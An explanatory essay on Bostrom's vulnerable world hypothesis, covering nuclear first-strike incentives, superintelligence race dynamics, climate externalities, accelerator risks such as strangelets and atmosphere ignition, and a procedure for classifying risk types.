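### Are nuclear arsenals becoming easier to destroy?

The safe first strike is a counterfactual, but some scholars think the real world is moving towards it. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technological advances are undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. In a talk with the same title, Lieber explained that states have relied on hardening and concealment since the start of the nuclear age. He said that more accurate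 weapons have made hardening less effective, and that a revolution in remote sensing has weakened concealment.

These changes resemble two of the three in the safe-first-strike scenario. Better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find, as with the trackable submarines. More accurate missiles make hardened weapons easier to destroy, much as if the weapons were more fragile. Bostrom, who cites the article, lists data processing, drones, AI and improved delivery systems as further threats to deterrence, and says that states with small and unsophisticated arsenals are especially exposed. This fits the missile arithmetic above, in which a small force is far easier to eliminate than a large one.

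Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. This may be sensible for the United States, since it lowers the damage an enemy could do. But every improvement makes the enemy's weapons less secure and gives the enemy more reason to fear an attack. If the enemy then prepares to launch earlier in a crisis, both countries may be in more danger than before. Both governments would have acted as normal governments do, which is typical of a type-2a vulnerability.

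Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas questioned the thesis in a response in the same journal, part of the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2018). The argument was not entirely new in 2017. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, recalls that its two proponents had questioned entrenched beliefs more than ten years earlier in "The End of MAD?" (mutually assured destruction).

A first strike is safe in Bostrom's sense only if the attacker expects to destroy nearly all of the enemy's arsenal, so it is not enough that arsenals are easier to attack than they used to be. In the payoff example, retaliation from a few surviving submarines could keep the attacker's loss close to 90. A government would also have to trust a complicated operation that nobody can rehearse in full against a real enemy. The growing vulnerability that Lieber and Press describe could still matter, because a government that merely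 suspects its weapons are vulnerable may use them before it loses them.

### Attacking for gain

In the safe first strike scenario, governments attack because they are afraid. Bostrom also imagines a world in which they would profit from attacking. If a new manufacturing or energy technology made physical resources much more valuable, or population growth made farmland scarce again, conquest might bring large economic gains. A state that had used nuclear weapons might also find it easier to coerce others, because they would know it was willing to use them again.

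Some international relations scholars believe that conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has been a major cause of peace, though others disagree. If the first view is right, peace depends partly on an economic fact that technology could change.

The payoff example shows how much difference a gain would make. Suppose that striking an enemy who would have waited is now worth +5 instead of −10, and that the other numbers are the same as in the table. The expected value of striking is

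5 × (1 − q) − 60q = 5 − 65q,

which is greater than −100q for every possible value of q. Each side does better by striking whatever it expects the other to do. If both follow this reasoning, both end at −60, when they could have had 0. In the original example, two governments that could convince each other of their peaceful intentions would have no reason to fight. Here reassurance would be useless, because a government that was certain of its neighbour's peaceful intentions would have an easy victim.

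### Regimes that kill their own people

Bostrom mentions a special case in which several regimes together reach the threshold for devastation by killing their own populations. Suppose, very pessimistically, that political leaders would kill a very large part of their people if it helped them keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually fail, because it would cause revolts and ruin the economy. Both obstacles might disappear if a centralized AI police force could put down any resistance and robots could easily replace human workers.

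Bostrom points out that the same technologies would also weaken the motive. A ruler with such a police force would not need to kill people to stay in power, and an automated economy might be so rich that a small share of national income would give every citizen a high standard of living.

This case fits the definition of type-2a less neatly than nuclear war does. Devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, and only India and China have that many people, so genocide by almost any one regime would fall short unless others did the same. The case also stretches the idea of normal motives. The pessimist and his critics would disagree about whether an ordinary ruler would commit genocide once it became safe and profitable.

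### A race to build superintelligence

Actors can also face incentives to take a risk that none of them wants. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to develop machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a decision to test the first atomic bomb despite a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere.

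In such cases the harm is a risk externality, a risk that one actor's choice imposes on others. If a developer launches a system with a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilization, everyone bears that risk, including people who would get little of the benefit.

A developer might do this even if it cared only about safety. Suppose the leader can launch now with a 10 per cent risk of devastation, or wait a year and reduce its own risk to 1 per cent. If it waits, there is an 80 per cent chance that a less careful competitor will launch first, with a risk of 20 per cent. Assume that whoever launches first ends the race. The total risk from waiting is

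0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%,

so the leader does better to launch now. If both developers could commit themselves to waiting until the risk was 1 per cent, they would avoid nine tenths of the danger. On these numbers the leader should wait only if the competitor's chance of launching first is below about 47 per cent.

The calculation depends on the leader's opinion of its competitor, which may be unfair. If two developers each think the other is reckless, both have a reason to hurry, like the burglar and the householder. Developers who want to launch for other reasons, such as profit, may also exaggerate a competitor's recklessness.

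Governments might also attack each other over such a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would see a state close to superintelligence as about to gain lasting dominance, and so would have a reason to sabotage its projects first, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The three hope that the threat of sabotage would discourage states from racing, much as nuclear deterrence discourages attacks. But a government with a secure second strike can wait until after an attack to respond, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival finishes. A government that doubted it would notice a rival's progress in time would have a reason to act early.

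Bostrom thinks future type-2a black balls could also come from biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing or vast swarms of killer drones.

### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a counterfactual in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that people might be facing a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. He adds that the problem would be worse if fossil fuels were more abundant and cheaper to extract, if clean energy were more expensive and harder to develop, or if greenhouse gases built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly shot up. The scenario may threaten civilization only if geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is also infeasible.

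In a note, Bostrom acknowledges a weakness in the scenario. In the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animals first appeared, the air contained about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a little more than three doublings of the level when he was writing, which was about 410. If the climate had been as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the scenario supposes, those levels would presumably have seriously disrupted the evolution of complex life, and civilization would probably not exist.

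He therefore offers a more realistic version, in which the pollutant is something that hardly exists in nature, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Countries phased out these industrial chemicals under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, because they damage the ozone layer, but they are also very powerful greenhouse gases per kilogram. Industry could have found CFCs useful on a far greater scale, and their effect on the climate could have been dramatic, cumulative and slow to appear. People could not have inferred from the Earth's history that such emissions were safe, because the atmosphere had never contained significant quantities of CFCs. By the time anyone noticed the damage, factories and households everywhere might have depended on them.

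### Why nobody stops

In both versions, each person gets the whole benefit of a damaging action and bears almost none of the harm. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, after shared pastures that farmers ruin because each gains by adding another animal. Suppose that eight billion people have an average income of 14,000 dollars a year. Each can do something that saves 100 dollars a year and causes damage of 7,500 dollars, spread evenly over everyone in the world. The person's own share of the damage is

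7,500 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000009 dollars.

So the action is worth almost exactly 100 dollars to each person who takes it, no matter what the others do. But if everyone takes it, each person gains 100 dollars and loses 7,500, for a net loss of 7,400 dollars, or about 53 per cent of income. If a loss that size continued for more than a decade, it would count as civilizational devastation.

If only one person in a million took the action, 8,000 people would take it, and the damage would come to less than one cent for each person in the world. An apocalyptic residual of that size could not cause devastation this way, even deliberately.

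This situation has the same structure as the first-strike scenario in which conquest is profitable, because each player gains from the damaging action regardless of what the others do. But here there are eight billion players, and one person's restraint would have no noticeable effect. Even people who fully understand the problem may carry on, unless they are altruistic enough to give up the 100 dollars or somebody makes them stop.

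Real emissions have a similar structure. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate come to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). On these figures, a person responsible for five tonnes a year, roughly the world average, adds about 2.5 trillionths of a degree each year. Even whole countries can look insignificant in one year's figures. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the largest national increase in 2025 was in the United States, at 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This was about 0.2 per cent of the world's 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions.

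### How much warming is likely?

Bostrom's article takes its projections from a 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Forecasts then typically put warming at between 3 and 4.5 °C by 2100, compared with 2000, if the world took no significant action to reduce emissions. The outlook has improved since. In November 2025 the newspaper Dawn reported that the world had been on course for around 4 °C when governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade earlier. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.8 °C this century under current policies, down from 3.1 °C in the previous year's edition.

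UNEP's 2026 report, published on 21 October, again projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue. Mail & Guardian reports that warming would be 2.6 °C if countries kept their climate pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1 °C if they also met their net-zero targets. A year earlier, the projection for pledges was 2.3 to 2.5 °C. A co-author cited by Daily Sabah attributes the increase to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP measures warming from pre-industrial times, and the world has already warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since then. The 2014 projections measure warming from 2000, when some had already happened, so the improvement since 2014 is somewhat larger than a direct comparison suggests.

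The warming expected under current policies is therefore less than a fifth of the 15 °C in Bostrom's example. Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports that experts see a 10 per cent risk of more than 3.4 °C, but even 3.4 °C is far below 15 °C. Warming of about 3 °C can do enormous harm without killing 1.2 billion people or halving the world economy for over a decade. UNEP warns of irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs, and under current policies temperatures would keep rising after 2100.

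## How could a technology cause devastation by accident?

Bostrom defines a type-0 vulnerability as one in which a technology carries a hidden danger and the "default outcome" once somebody discovers the technology is "inadvertent" devastation. The people who use it don't know how dangerous it is, so it can end in disaster without anyone being malicious, frightened or selfish. Burning fossil fuels today doesn't fit this definition, because the people who do it can easily find out that they are warming the planet.

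For Bostrom, an unintended disaster counts as "inadvertent" only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The main actors would have gone ahead even if they could all have trusted each other, because they mistakenly believe that the technology's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He also assumes that they are normally responsible people who have given the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny, so recklessness with a known danger does not count.

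The definition also requires devastation to be the "default outcome". A technology with only a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world is not a type-0 vulnerability, because its default outcome is that nothing happens. But someone who is unsure about the physics might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a technology is a type-0 vulnerability. When physicists estimate the danger from a particle accelerator, they are mostly estimating the chance that the laws of physics make devastation the default outcome of running it.

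### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history and might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and it did not ignite in the Trinity test of July 1945.

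Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained why in a 1946 report, written a year after Trinity. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. But the electrons in the air radiate energy away quickly, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. Where they were unsure, the physicists exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen fuses very readily. Even so, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion released it. The margin became small at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any then under consideration could have produced them.

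Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out a self-spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They calculated that the oceans would need to contain about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do now, and that even then it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to set them off.

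The 1946 report does not estimate a probability, but the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly gave one in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, which Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the three-in-a-million figure. When he contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and called it "far, far too large".

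### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos did make a serious mistake about another bomb. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 used an early hydrogen bomb that contained lithium. The designers calculated that it would release 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. They had assumed that only one of lithium's two important isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, contributed more energy. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

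The scientists behind the Castle Bravo calculation were experts who knew the stakes were high, and they gave a range to allow for uncertainty. But their model of the reaction was incomplete, and the range didn't account for that. Bostrom says it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere.

### Why "Castle Bravissimo" is a doubtful example

Bostrom combines the two histories into a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo". If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7, all life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

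Bostrom thinks this case is ambiguous, although it looks like a clear type-0 vulnerability. Suppose the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and had known that settling the matter would take ten more years of study. A 1 per cent chance of killing 2.3 billion people amounts to 23 million expected deaths, so they would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and might have gone ahead to prevent a Nazi nuclear monopoly. Ignition would still have been an accident, but they would have taken the risk because of a rival, which makes this a type-2a vulnerability, like the race to build superintelligence.

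The case is type-2a if the scientists would have waited had they been sure that nobody else was building a bomb. It is type-0 if they would have tested the bomb anyway because they had wrongly calculated that it was safe. A race might still contribute to an honest error, since people in a hurry check their work less.

The rival may also be less of a threat than people think. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggesting that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

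### Surprising strangelets

Bostrom therefore offers a cleaner example, a physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter. Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two types of quark, up and down. Strange matter also contains a third type, the strange quark. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it on their own, because many of their quarks would have to change at once. But a small lump of strange matter, or strangelet, might convert the nuclei it touched.

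Whether a strangelet would be dangerous depends on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would gather around it and keep other nuclei away, as they do in an ordinary atom. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. This would make the strangelet positive for a while, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and keep growing until no material was left.

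People began to worry about this in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek seems to have started the controversy by accident. While trying to calm fears that the collider would make a black hole, he mentioned strangelets as a more respectable possibility, though he thought a disaster "not plausible".

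Wilczek was one of four physicists who reviewed the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, published in 2000, found that a dangerous strangelet would require four things to be true at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make one, and its stable form would have to be negative. They thought each of these unlikely. For example, a strangelet is cold and dense, whereas a collision of gold nuclei is extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They estimated that it would take about 10^46 collisions to produce one negative strangelet of a plausible size. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the probability was about

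2 × 10^11 / 10^46 = 2 × 10^−35.

Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would definitely stop a dangerous strangelet from growing if a collider made one.

### Has nature already done the experiment?

Another argument that particle accelerators are safe relies less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they should have done so long ago.

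The argument works well for vacuum decay, another disaster physicists have considered. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues used this figure to put the chance of a disaster at RHIC below 2 × 10^−36 for iron nuclei and below 2 × 10^−26 for gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays.

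The argument is weaker for strangelets. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without destroying it. But a strangelet made this way might move so fast that further collisions would break it up, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. So Arnon Dar and two colleagues studied collisions in open space, where strangelets could slow down and later fall into new stars, which would explode. Dar's group used the number of such explosions that astronomers see to put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10^−8. This assumes that the strangelets last long enough to reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways such bounds could fail, but accepted that these did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking RHIC was safe.

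Kent later objected to how the physicists had interpreted their numbers. With six billion people alive, a risk bound of 2 × 10^−8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Moon, 10^−5, allows up to 60,000. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but they withdrew this after Kent criticized it. Kent argued that a policy as strict as the usual one for radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 10^−15 per year, even without counting future generations. These bounds are upper limits, so the real risk could have been far below 10^−5.

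The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could not have observed its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if such disasters were common, everyone alive to think about them would be on a planet that had escaped them. The survival of the other planets and of very old stars is better evidence, because people could have noticed their destruction. But even this does not help with vacuum decay, since nobody could see the bubble coming.

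For vacuum decay they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that a typical region of space lasted only a billion years before something destroyed it. The chance that a region survived for t billion years would be e^(−t), so a region would be about 60 times likelier to survive for 5 billion years than for 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They took from the Brookhaven review that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, which gives an accelerator risk below

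1 / (1,000 × 1,000,000,000) = 10^−12 per year.

A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, claims that the reasoning contains a fundamental error and disputes the final figure. A planet's formation date is informative only if a disaster can strike before the planet exists and prevent it from ever supporting life. Most of the proposed disasters do not work like this. Hostile robots from space, for instance, would presumably colonize existing planets instead of waiting for new ones to form. This is a good objection to using the date for every kind of catastrophe, but it hardly applies to vacuum decay, which would destroy the region where a planet was going to form.

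The same questions came up again for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10^31 in the visible universe. They did not rely on these numbers alone, because the LHC's collisions could make slower products than cosmic rays do, and slower products might be more dangerous. The main worry was now tiny black holes, which physicists expect to evaporate at once, though nobody has directly observed this. If they did not evaporate, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. Even neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. The dangerous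 kinds would have destroyed these stars, but astronomers can see that such stars survive.

Ellis and colleagues also found that strangelets were less likely at the LHC than at RHIC, and CERN reports that the LHC's first heavy-ion data confirmed the key assumptions. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which is a weakness, since Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiments. CERN's governing council did ask for another opinion. According to the Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five other physicists examined the safety documents in response.

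### When the safety argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, has spoken of a probability of disaster below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to be that sure of anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculation of this sort gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

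P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion. If the physicists refined their calculation and got 10^−40 instead, the total risk would fall by only about 0.1 per cent, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

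A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he greatly underestimated the age of the Earth, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The Castle Bravo designers had the right theory but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric. The strangelet argument of Dar and his colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that something is wrong. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and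 Bostrom noticed the problem with inferring safety from survival.

When the calculated risk is almost zero, correcting for flaws in the calculation will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that taking such tiny chances seriously would rule out every activity, since even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They admit that their own argument could be flawed, but even someone who thought this was 90 per cent likely should raise the risk in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

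The weakest point in this reasoning is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what that chance is, and an experiment can still be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. Suppose that, without the safety argument, each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet still had only a 1 in 100 chance of being true. If these chances were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 100 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would add a risk of only 1 in 100 billion. But the chances may not be independent, because one misunderstanding about quarks could affect several of the conditions.

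For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk that society might accept. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that the safety report had not shown this and should not be the last word. A single calculation cannot remove the risk of a flawed argument, but independent arguments can reduce it, because all of them would have to fail. The LHC argument about black holes is strong in this way, since the evidence from dense stars matters only if the theory that black holes evaporate is wrong.

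Bostrom accepts the point about hidden flaws. He thinks the calculated chance of a strangelet disaster is completely negligible, and that if one did happen, an error in the analysis would be a much more likely explanation than extraordinarily bad luck. He also notes that even this example may involve some failure of coordination. The officials who fund accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity than taxpayers do, and countries may build accelerators for prestige.

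### Would leaving the semi-anarchic default condition help?

A world could leave the semi-anarchic default condition completely and still be devastated by accident. In such a world, police can stop any crime, states keep all their agreements, and nobody wants to hurt anyone. But if an ordinary review wrongly found no danger in a planned accelerator, physicists would get permission to build it and would destroy the planet. This is why Bostrom leaves the semi-anarchic default condition out of his definition of a type-0 vulnerability.

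This is a problem for the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that devastation becomes extremely likely "unless" civilization sufficiently leaves that condition. If "unless" means only that devastation is extremely likely for a civilization that stays, a type-0 technology is enough to make the hypothesis true. If it also means that leaving would prevent the devastation, a type-0 technology is a counterexample. Bostrom's argument for stronger policing and governance needs the second meaning, so type-0 risks do not support it the way the other types do.

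A better-organized world could still avoid some accidents. Suppose that 20 countries each assess a new technology, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a fatal danger. If they decide separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If the 20 countries had to share their findings and agree, one that noticed the danger could stop the rest. But a disaster that could have been prevented this way is a failure of coordination, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's strict definition of type-0. In a true type-0 case, all 20 make the same mistake, perhaps because their scientists learned the same physics from the same textbooks.

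A world government could also enforce a ten-year delay while scientists studied a suspected danger, or require far more scrutiny than is usual now. But these powers would help only if the government chose to be that cautious. Bostrom mentions in a note that leaders with strong powers of surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase type-0 vulnerabilities.

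## How is a real risk assigned to a type, and what do the types leave out?

Bostrom defines and illustrates the four types but gives no procedure for classifying a new case. The procedure below is a reconstruction from his definitions.

1. Suppose that everyone involved is responsible, has given the technology ordinary scrutiny, and can trust the others to keep agreements. Would they still use it in the way that leads to devastation? If so, the vulnerability is type-0.
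2. If not, does the devastation depend on people with unusual, destructive motives? If so, it is type-1.
3. If not, can one actor cause the devastation alone? If so, it is type-2a. If it takes a great many actors, it is type-2b.

"Use" here means the harmful act, not the research that made it possible. The easy nukes story is type-1 rather than type-0 because responsible physicists would willingly have studied the atom but would not have blown up a city.

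The procedure also assumes that the technology leads to devastation by default. The types describe states of technology rather than single incidents. A terrorist attack that kills a thousand people does not reveal a type-1 vulnerability, and neither does a plot to kill billions that would almost certainly fail.

### The same pathogen in different hands

Suppose biologists discover how to make a contagious agent that could kill billions of people. If enough small groups can make it, the vulnerability is type-1, because only someone like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo would want to release it.

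If only governments can make a biological weapon, its type depends on their incentives. Bostrom mentions biological weapons as a possible source of type-2a vulnerabilities, but an ordinary government has little reason to release a disease that would spread back to its own people. A secret vaccine could change this, since the government might then expect to survive an attack that would ruin its enemy, much as in the safe-first-strike scenario. Without a vaccine, perhaps only a ruler who did not care how many of his own people died would use the weapon. That case would be closer to type-1, even though the attacker is a state, since governments can have unusual motives too.

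An escape from a laboratory is harder to classify, because its type depends on what the staff knew and why they went ahead. If they examined the work in the usual way and saw no danger, the case is type-0. If they knew about the danger but feared that a rival laboratory would get there first, it is type-2a, like the version of Castle Bravissimo in which physicists fear a German bomb. If they knew the danger, had no rival and were sloppy, neither type fits.

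If 200 laboratories work with the agent and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of letting it escape, the chance of at least one escape in 20 years is about 55 per cent. This case is type-2a if ordinary incentives such as prestige keep the laboratories going, because a single escape is enough to devastate civilization. It resembles type-2b in that each laboratory gets the whole benefit of its own research and adds very little to the total risk. However, a type-2b actor does a small amount of damage, whereas each of these laboratories has a small chance of doing an enormous amount. A laboratory with a dozen employees is an odd example of a "powerful actor", but it fits the type because it could cause that much damage.

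### A country that cools the planet alone

Suppose a country suffering badly from heat starts reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which disrupts the rainfall that billions of people depend on. The vulnerability is type-0 if all countries would have approved the plan because they had misjudged its effects. It is type-2a if the others would have objected, but the country went ahead because it would get most of the benefit and they would bear most of the risk.

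The case is harder to classify if the country honestly believed that everyone would benefit. Bostrom calls this sort of problem the unilateralist's curse. When many actors share goals but judge the evidence differently, and each can act alone, even a very unwise decision becomes likely, because only the most optimistic actor has to make it. The case is not type-0, because the other countries would have stopped the plan if they could, and it is not type-1, because nobody wanted to do harm. The procedure therefore gives type-2a, but this is a poor fit, because a type-2a incentive would tempt a wide range of normal governments, and most would have decided against this plan.

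The procedure assigns a type to every risk, because any risk that is not type-0 or type-1 ends up in one of the two forms of type-2. The assigned type is therefore worth checking against its definition.

Geoengineering could also protect against the scenario of worse global warming, so one technology might remove a type-2b vulnerability and create a type-2a one. If it became cheap enough for private individuals to use, it might also create a type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom advises against developing any form of geoengineering that would let "random individuals" drastically change the climate.

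### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody had made one, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade. The group, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror life, recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe.

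If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, they could easily have become a type-0 vulnerability. Scientists had ordinary reasons to make them and might have gone ahead in good faith. Responsible scientists who believe the warning will not make them, so the case is no longer type-0, even though nothing about the bacteria has changed. Some people might still make them to do harm, which is a type-1 danger if the work becomes easy enough. Laboratories or states might also take the risk to get ahead of a rival, which is type-2a. The warning may have made the type-1 danger slightly worse by giving malicious people the idea.

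### Technologies that change type as they spread

A technology can also change type as it becomes easier to use. Bostrom suggests that some black balls might be so difficult to use at first that only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory could do so for several years. Suppose there are 500 such specialists, one person in a million is willing to cause devastation, and a single success is enough. The chance that even one of the specialists is willing is then only about 1 in 2,000. If five million people later learn the technique, the chance that at least one is willing rises to more than 99 per cent. In the early years the technology is hardly a type-1 vulnerability, though it might already be type-2a if governments have the technique and a reason to use it.

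Nuclear weapons raise several types of risk. Before the Trinity test, the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere was a candidate for type-0. The arms race then created a type-2a danger. There would also be a type-1 danger if small groups could easily make the explosive material.

It is unclear how many actors can use the existing nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that for much of the Cold War, American authority to launch extended several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch without that authority. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. An officer who launched a missile out of fanaticism would belong to the apocalyptic residual, even if the government that built the missile had acted out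 of ordinary fear.

In the CFC version of worse global warming, the type depends on when people discover that the chemicals heat the planet. Until then, even governments that cooperate perfectly will allow them. If the damage is already devastating by the time scientists make the discovery, the vulnerability is type-0. If there is still time to stop, but factories and households keep using the chemicals because it benefits them, it is type-2b.

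### Malicious, careless or structural?

Sorting disasters by malicious, careless or structural causes captures Bostrom's typology only partly. "Malicious" describes type-1 fairly well, although his list of motives includes delusion and curiosity. "Structural" is a reasonable name for type-2, in which the incentives would lead most people in the same position to do harm. "Careless" is wrong for type-0, because the people in a type-0 case have examined the technology as carefully as people normally do.

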